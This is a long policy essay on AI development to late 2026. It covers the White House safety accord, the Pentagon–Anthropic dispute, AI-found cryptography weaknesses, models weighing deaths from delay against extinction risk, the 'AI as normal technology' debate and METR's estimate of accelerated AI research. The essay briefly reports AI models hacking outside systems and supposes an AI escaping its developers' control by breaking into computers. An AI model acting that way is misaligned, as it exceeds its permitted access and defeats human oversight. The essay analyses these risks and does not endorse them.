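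Events up to December 2026 mostly fit this picture. In late September, President Trump brought the heads of leading AI companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The companies agreed to outside evaluation and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord mentions possible future laws but proposes none.

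Days later, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, as Aschenbrenner expected. But Trump asked the group to coordinate agencies and consult companies and the public, not to build AI.

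Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help push Washington towards The Project. The accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, including cases of OpenAI's models hacking outside systems. The government, however, responded by asking the companies to supervise themselves. Aschenbrenner also expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, but Trump was promising not to "stifle" the technology.

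None of this refutes his central forecast, because he expected The Project to start between late 2026 and 2028, and only the earliest date has arrived. The leading companies have not merged. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. A successful theft could remain secret, so public evidence cannot settle whether he was right.

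### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the cryptography findings

The government came closest to compelling a company's cooperation in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to meet defence needs.

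Aschenbrenner had expected officials to reject letting a private company decide how the military may use its most powerful technology, and Hegseth's threat fits that expectation. The dispute arose over models well short of the superintelligence he had in mind, and before AI had produced a century of progress in a decade. The dispute also shows what the country might lose if the state took full control. The company was refusing to help with something that many citizens would also oppose, and a laboratory under military command could not easily have refused.

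On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

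This is the clearest case so far of private AI research producing knowledge of great value to intelligence agencies. The companies handled it with some of the secrecy and official contact that Aschenbrenner wanted, yet they kept their staff, models and management. That weakens his claim that only a government project could manage such discoveries. But it is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new security would stop a determined foreign intelligence service. This outcome also depended on the companies choosing to report their findings. Clayton said it was critical that they act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House accord.

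The public warning went less smoothly. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called for immediately speeding up the replacement of old encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that the value of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Agencies under the same president had issued both statements, so a single chain of command would not necessarily have produced a clearer message.

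The findings also bear on how long a lead in AI research lasts. Two companies found weaknesses separately and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". A country that made such a discovery first could read its rivals' secrets until they made the same discovery or changed their encryption. Changing encryption takes far longer than finding a flaw in it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and government departments with older equipment have to make the same change.

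## The argument that delaying AI costs lives

Some writers want everyone to develop AI faster because people are dying of diseases it might cure, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to hurry because China might get superintelligence first. About 60 million people die each year. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most diseases within a decade, starting that decade a year later would mean millions of people die who could have lived. The *cost of delay* is the deaths and lost benefits that follow if a beneficial technology arrives later.

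In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". In response, Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end.

Readers argued over a similar charge in an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One said that delayed medicine is a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before finding a cure. Another answered that forcing a surgeon at gunpoint to stop operating plainly harms the patient, and that a law against AI development is more like that. The surgeon comparison works only if the operation endangers nobody else. An official who stops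 an operation that might kill everyone in the hospital is not a murderer, even if the patient then dies. Whether slowing AI is wrong therefore depends on how large the danger is and how much of it a delay would remove.

### Lives lost and risk avoided

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 60 million deaths a year is about 0.73 per cent of them. If AI would prevent every death, 0.73 per cent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay, while extinction would kill all of them. Counting only those people, the delay saves lives in expectation only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would prevent 30 per cent of deaths, the threshold is about 0.22 points.

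How hard that is depends on the size of the initial risk. The table gives the share of the risk that a year of extra safety work would have to remove.

| Extinction risk without the delay | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent 30% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% of the risk | 1% of the risk |
| 5% | 15% of the risk | 4% of the risk |
| 1% | 73% of the risk | 22% of the risk |

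If someone puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent, a year of research would only have to reduce it slightly to justify the delay. But if AI would prevent every death, anyone who puts the risk below 0.73 per cent should expect a year's delay to lose more lives than it saves, even if the research removed the risk entirely.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the threshold, because most people who die are old. If AI cured their diseases without stopping ageing, each might gain ten years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. The threshold would then be a quarter as high, about 0.18 points if AI prevented every death from disease and accident over the length of the delay. If AI stopped ageing altogether, old and young would have equally long lives ahead of them, and the threshold would return to 0.73. Counting relief from illness and poverty would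 raise it further, because a delay postpones that too.

Slow trials and rollout affect when the extra deaths from delaying AI happen, but hardly change how many there are. Suppose cures take ten years to reach patients. If AI arrives a year later, so do the cures, and the world loses a year of their full benefit ten years from now instead of today.

### Counting people not yet born

Counting future generations changes the calculation. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, then every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

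Bostrom then argued that anyone persuaded by this number should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down technology by years or decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this reckoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That threshold is about seven million times lower than the one for people now alive.

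Many people do not think that someone who is never born has lost anything. On a *person-affecting* view, morality concerns people who exist or will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that someone with this view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive, but he did not calculate the balance. Someone with an intermediate view, who gives future people as much total weight as everyone now alive, would halve the threshold of 0.73 points.

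### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out the person-affecting case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

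A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk each year, and finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18 per cent and saves two people in a hundred. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also loses two in a hundred. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the formula gives a wait of only eight months.

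The death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high for this purpose. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly, so that a fortieth of the population dies in each year of waiting. But most people will die decades from now, and only 0.73 per cent die each year. The table shows how the wait changes when the formula uses 0.73 per cent instead.

| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall in the risk | Bostrom's wait | Wait if 0.73% die each year |
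|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | about 12 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | about 27 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | about 20 years |

The longer waits would shrink somewhat because today's population will grow older. A 12-year wait, for example, would become about ten years. Even so, this one simplification is a good part of why the model yields short waits.

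The best wait also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait is zero. He points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

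Critics object most to the model's omission of future people. In the online discussion, one reader rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the best wait in the eight-month case would become 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. Jan Kulveit added that the model ignores some wishes of people alive today, such as wanting the world not to end. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his whole position, and that he had isolated one part of a complicated moral question to study it. He also writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

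Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that a person with heart disease can accept or refuse surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. His objection applies even if Bostrom's numbers are right, because most people might still refuse a bet that is good on average. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even larger ones. The people in charge of a launch might therefore be willing to take more risk than is good for everyone else.

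### What risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. (He is not the Jones discussed earlier in connection with research bottlenecks.) In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year it is used. He made up the 1 per cent to illustrate the trade-off.

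Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, and extra consumption adds less. Jones shows that a society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion*, which in his model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

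With risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. All these answers are sensitive to the assumptions. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all, because a year of life is already worth more than five times yearly consumption.

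In Jones's second model, all the risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and then if it also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
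| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because extra years do not lose value the way extra wealth does. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent in the same equation, so nearly all of the 29 per cent comes from medicine. If AI brought the same fast growth but cut deaths by only a tenth, the highest justifiable risk would be about 10 per cent.

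These figures compare adopting AI now with never having it. A society that would accept a 29 per cent risk on those terms should still wait if a few years of research could reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, but acknowledges that many would consider the first worse.

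The now-or-never choice also explains a result that seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. If society could adopt the same AI ten years later, almost all of those generations would live longer anyway, so rushing would help them little and could prevent them from existing.

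Society can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American officials place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its income to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Safety spending would not delay cures, so people who worry most about the harm from delay have a strong reason to support it.

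### Would a delay postpone the cures?

The estimated death toll of a year's delay assumes that every cure would come a year later. That is true only if AI progress is what limits how soon cures arrive. Much of the work of getting a new drug to patients is running trials, building factories and training doctors, and some of it could continue during a pause. If regulators and hospitals used the year to expand trials, and cures came six months late instead of twelve, the threshold of 0.73 points would halve. If trials were already at capacity, an extra year's supply of drug candidates might save almost nobody.

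A pause also doesn't have to cover all AI. Fortune's reply to Andreessen depends on the distinction between narrow and general systems, and so does Tegmark's proposal to build controllable tools instead of superintelligence. AlphaFold is useful to biologists but cannot run a company or write its own successor. If narrower systems could deliver half of the medical gains, pausing the most general ones would delay only the other half. This reply is weaker if progress on the hardest diseases requires a system that can direct whole research programmes, as Amodei's forecast assumes.

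Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face the same delays, yet his basic model has the death rate fall as soon as superintelligence is launched. Adding a ten-year lag to his model barely changes the best launch date, since the lag is the same whenever the launch happens. But the lag removes much of the medical advantage that superintelligence seems to have over narrower tools in the first decade.

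Bostrom agrees that medical progress by any route would mean fewer deaths while waiting for superintelligence. If people became confident that the death rate would fall by 90 per cent in five years' time, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at today's rate. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is. He replied that technical progress on ageing has so far been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

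### What a pause would buy

Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they can test the finished system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, safety research then reduces risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If a pause began at that stage with the risk at 20 per cent, the first four months would cut the risk by about six percentage points. Deaths during those months would offset about 0.22 points of that gain, even if AI could have prevented all of them. The pause is clearly worthwhile if research goes anything like that well, but Bostrom assumed these rates rather than measuring them.

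He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety research is slow until the system exists, the best plan in his model is to build the system sooner and then pause before launching it. In one scenario with an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best plan eliminates a five-year wait for the technology and then pauses for 1.3 years. Developers would have to pause just when launching would bring them the most profit and power. If they did not, hurrying would bring the danger sooner without the research that was supposed to reduce it.

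*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also models when to pause. Pausing later can help because stronger AI makes safety research more productive and the findings have less time to go out of date. In one case, half of safety knowledge remains useful after each unit of progress in AI capability, so only an eighth is still useful after three units. But if somewhat weaker systems could already help someone build a biological weapon, an early pause might prevent a disaster that a late one would miss.

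Developers can also use a pause to learn how safe a system is. Bostrom adds regular safety tests to one version of his model, so that developers launch sooner after a pass and later after a fail. In a typical scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. The tests help only if developers are willing to wait longer after a fail.

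He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might continue in secret or in military laboratories, or better chips might accumulate and make progress more abrupt when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. One reader objected that several of these describe a pause that failed, so they are not reasons against one that works. That is fair, but a government has to decide before it knows whether a pause will work. If a year's pause could remove two percentage points of risk but had only a one in three chance of working, its expected benefit would be about 0.67 points. That is just short of the threshold if AI would prevent all deaths, and three times the threshold if it would prevent 30 per cent of them.

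Economic models do not settle the matter either. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

### If progress is slower

How many lives a delay would lose depends on the compression premise. If AI would prevent 5 per cent of deaths instead of 30, the break-even threshold falls from 0.22 percentage points to 0.04, and a year of even mediocre safety research could justify the delay. An economist who argues that trials and laboratories will keep medicine advancing at its old pace has also answered most of Andreessen's charge.

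The same economist has weakened some of the warnings, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning about many crises at once. If new weapons arrived at the usual rate, they would be less of a reason to slow AI down.

The benefits and dangers may not shrink by the same amount, because they come from different fields. How many people die because of a delay depends on how fast medicine advances, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computer science. An AI that escaped its developers' control by breaking into other computers would need no advance in medicine. Someone who expects dangerous software soon, but cures much later because trials are slow, has a strong case for waiting. The case for hurrying is strongest for someone who expects cures quickly and thinks the AI that finds them will be easy to control.

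## The case that institutions will set the pace

Slow clinical trials illustrate a wider argument against the compression premise, that an invention changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They explained later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

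### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that forecasts often treat as one. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, and *innovation* is building products that use them. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and matches each stage with its own kind of evidence. The last column of the table adds limits that he and Kapoor describe.

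| Stage | Example | Suitable evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Learning from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Habits and skills |
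| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, all of which they had to learn by experiment.

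Safety requirements slow development and adoption further. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step. In medicine, a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

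Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and risks come from using AI. They think an intelligence explosion in the laboratories would not by itself cause a technology explosion outside them.

They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. This is good evidence that people can have access to a tool without relying on it. But the survey is more than two years old, and it is little evidence about AI agents that can work alone for hours.

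### Competition, and AI inside institutions

One reply is that competition will make firms adapt faster, since a firm that waits 40 years to reorganise may not survive. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that in the self-driving car industry the most cautious company, Waymo, pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its competitors towards algorithmic feeds, the harm was hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow to act.

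"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis. That is a large gap for anyone judging Aschenbrenner's argument, because an army that fears losing a war has more reason to adopt an untested system than a taxi company does.

Another reply is that AI could do the reorganising. The pseudonymous blogger theahura, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), has yet to hear why AI could not do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. A new company staffed mostly by AI would have few habits to unlearn. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi disagree, arguing in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They are probably right about at least some institutions, since AI might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to want the treaty.

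How much this matters depends on how much of the work people must do. The LessWrong post *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people must do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 5.3 times as fast. Published estimates of the human share come from studies of how people spend their time now. None measures how much of the work people must do, so both sides are guessing at a number that would settle much of their disagreement.

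### From 2025 to 2026

In *What the AI debate is really about* (August 2024), the journalist Yglesias wrote that most people who seemed optimistic about AI were actually sceptical about superintelligence, and he called them "normalizers". Narayanan and Kapoor partly fit that description in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accepted that AI capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, but they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and considered superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

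Their position has since moved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. By November he and Kapoor had joined Rishi Bommasani in founding STABL, a research organisation one of whose aims is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

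Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They chart responses to AI on two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and the other for taking the bottlenecks seriously. Company heads who predict a compressed century score high on the first and low on the second. Some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing down AI capabilities, "surprisingly" score the same way. People who want technology to fit existing professions and rules score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously.

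Early results from tests by Kapoor and colleagues support some caution about self-improvement. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and those with easily checked answers.

The other change concerns institutions. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policy. The founders of STABL say that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They think anyone who points out that clinical trials will delay new drugs should go on to ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could make trials faster.

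This weakens the bottleneck argument as a forecast. If trials take years because of rules that people could change, then whether the compressed century happens is partly a political choice, and STABL's reforms would bring it closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse could welcome faster trials for the cures they would bring and still worry that the same reforms would let more inventions arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

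### More papers without more understanding

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) question an earlier step in the forecast, the assumption that more research leads to more progress. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially without a matching growth in progress, a pattern they call the production-progress paradox. AI could help every scientist who uses it and still harm science, because scientists compete for publications and citations, and a method that wins them more of both may not help anyone understand the world.

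Johan Chu and James Evans, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor had cited in their earlier essay, analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. According to the blog post *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a more recent study by Evans and other co-authors found that scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and are promoted sooner, but their research covers a smaller set of topics. AI may not be the cause of these associations, since scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may find it easier to use.

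MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast already allows for some of this, because they assume in their equation that ideas get harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI could make each unit of effort less productive by drawing researchers towards the same few problems and overloading the people who check results.

That would mean a lower λ, the equation's exponent for duplicated work. If progress depends only on thinking, halving λ from 0.75 to 0.375 cuts the conservative scenario from about 280 years of progress to about 100. The paradox could therefore remove most of the predicted acceleration and still leave a century of progress in a decade. To make the forecast wrong, it would have to combine with a shortage of equipment or experiments. The paradox also applies less to mathematics, where researchers can check a proof and know that they have learned something.

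### Automating ordinary work before research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that AI will transform the economy but doubt that it will do so mainly through research. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

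They therefore expect AI to add more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. By their figures, doubling labour in the economy would raise output by about 52 per cent, while doubling research would raise it by about 9 per cent. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate science first. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six could be done through reasoning and writing alone. Just one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing complicated studies. AI good enough to do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they expect waves of automation to put many people out of work well before science speeds up dramatically, giving the public plenty of warning. Their task classifications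 are rough, since they made some themselves and used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the rest. The classifications also suit laboratory science much better than mathematics or software, which need little physical work.

Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, one of them wrote that AI will eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain. Their "general automation explosion" is close to what Davidson and Hadshar call an industrial explosion. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, model the automation of both goods and ideas and find that slow human tasks hold back the rest. In their model, faster growth adds only 4 per cent to output by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060.

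A compressed century is still possible even though research accounts for a small share of past growth, because AI might increase research far more than anything else. If the relationship behind the 9 per cent figure held for a ten-million-fold rise in research, output would eventually increase about sevenfold, which is roughly a century of growth at the American rate of 1.9 per cent. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold over such a large range, or how long output would take to rise that much.

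Economic value is also a poor guide to danger. A new pathogen might kill millions without ever adding anything to national income.

### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Rapid progress in a few fields might cause a catastrophe while hospitals and factories were still working out how to use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about jobs therefore does not apply to misuse, where the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

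Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that attackers have a natural head start. Destroying things is easier than building them, so people find the harmful uses of a discovery before the helpful ones, and institutions need time to catch up. Defenders need that time to deal with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have coped with such shocks before. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense because developers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The early internet was still a painful time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause trouble too. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small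 government agencies are especially exposed.

Their remedy is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means paying experts to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software as well as in technology companies' products. Governments could make biological attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. All these measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

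Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government would need ever stricter controls to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, and one leak or cheaper training method could undo them. They also object to justifying such limits with estimates of extinction risk, which often differ by factors of ten or more and rest on no good record of similar events. On their view, nobody could use the break-even thresholds for a delay to set policy, because the case for waiting changes completely between a risk of 20 per cent and one of 1 per cent.

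Resilience is hard to achieve because defences have to spread through the same slow organisations as everything else. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around AI, it will probably not secure all its computers within a year. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work their plan requires. They see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time, and a few extra months would help most where defenders already know what to fix.

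### How much of the preparation is the same

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups and say that three would help whatever happens with AI. The first protects democracy, the free press and fair labour markets. The second strengthens technical expertise in government, research on risks, transparency and international cooperation. The third includes early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI.

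MacAskill and Moorhouse could support nearly all of this. They too want civil servants to understand and use advanced AI, and they fear that a few people will use it to take power. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is about preparing for automated AI research, but it also covers transparency, resilience and diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) plans both for a powerful technology that spreads through fallible institutions and for one that people may struggle to control.

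Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other proposals would be worth much less if institutions set the pace. A convention to divide up space resources could wait. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast world events meaningfully better than teams of trained people, so AI forecasting tools might also be less useful than hoped.

The sharpest conflict is over Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group of policies, which would encourage competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators. These policies would stop power from concentrating if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the same policies might make a superintelligence harder to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea of a long lead for the United States and its allies has the opposite weakness, since it could concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously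 and being ready to change course. Changing course is possible with a new regulator, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

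## Is research accelerating? The evidence at the end of 2026

How soon governments have to settle these questions depends on how fast research is moving. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse had to reason from inputs, such as computing power and the price of running models. By December 2026 people could measure some of the output too. AI research at one leading company seems to run about twice as fast as it did a year or two earlier, and some counts of results in mathematics and computer security have grown much more. Neither medicine nor the wider economy shows any sign of a tenfold change.

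### Anthropic and the factor of two

The most direct evidence about AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

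The public part of the case rests on an index that puts many benchmark scores on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

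Part of the rise may be a single jump. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger class of model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Moving to a larger model gives a company a one-time gain, whereas the gains from a steeper slope keep growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could fit a jump with no change of slope, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out.

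METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

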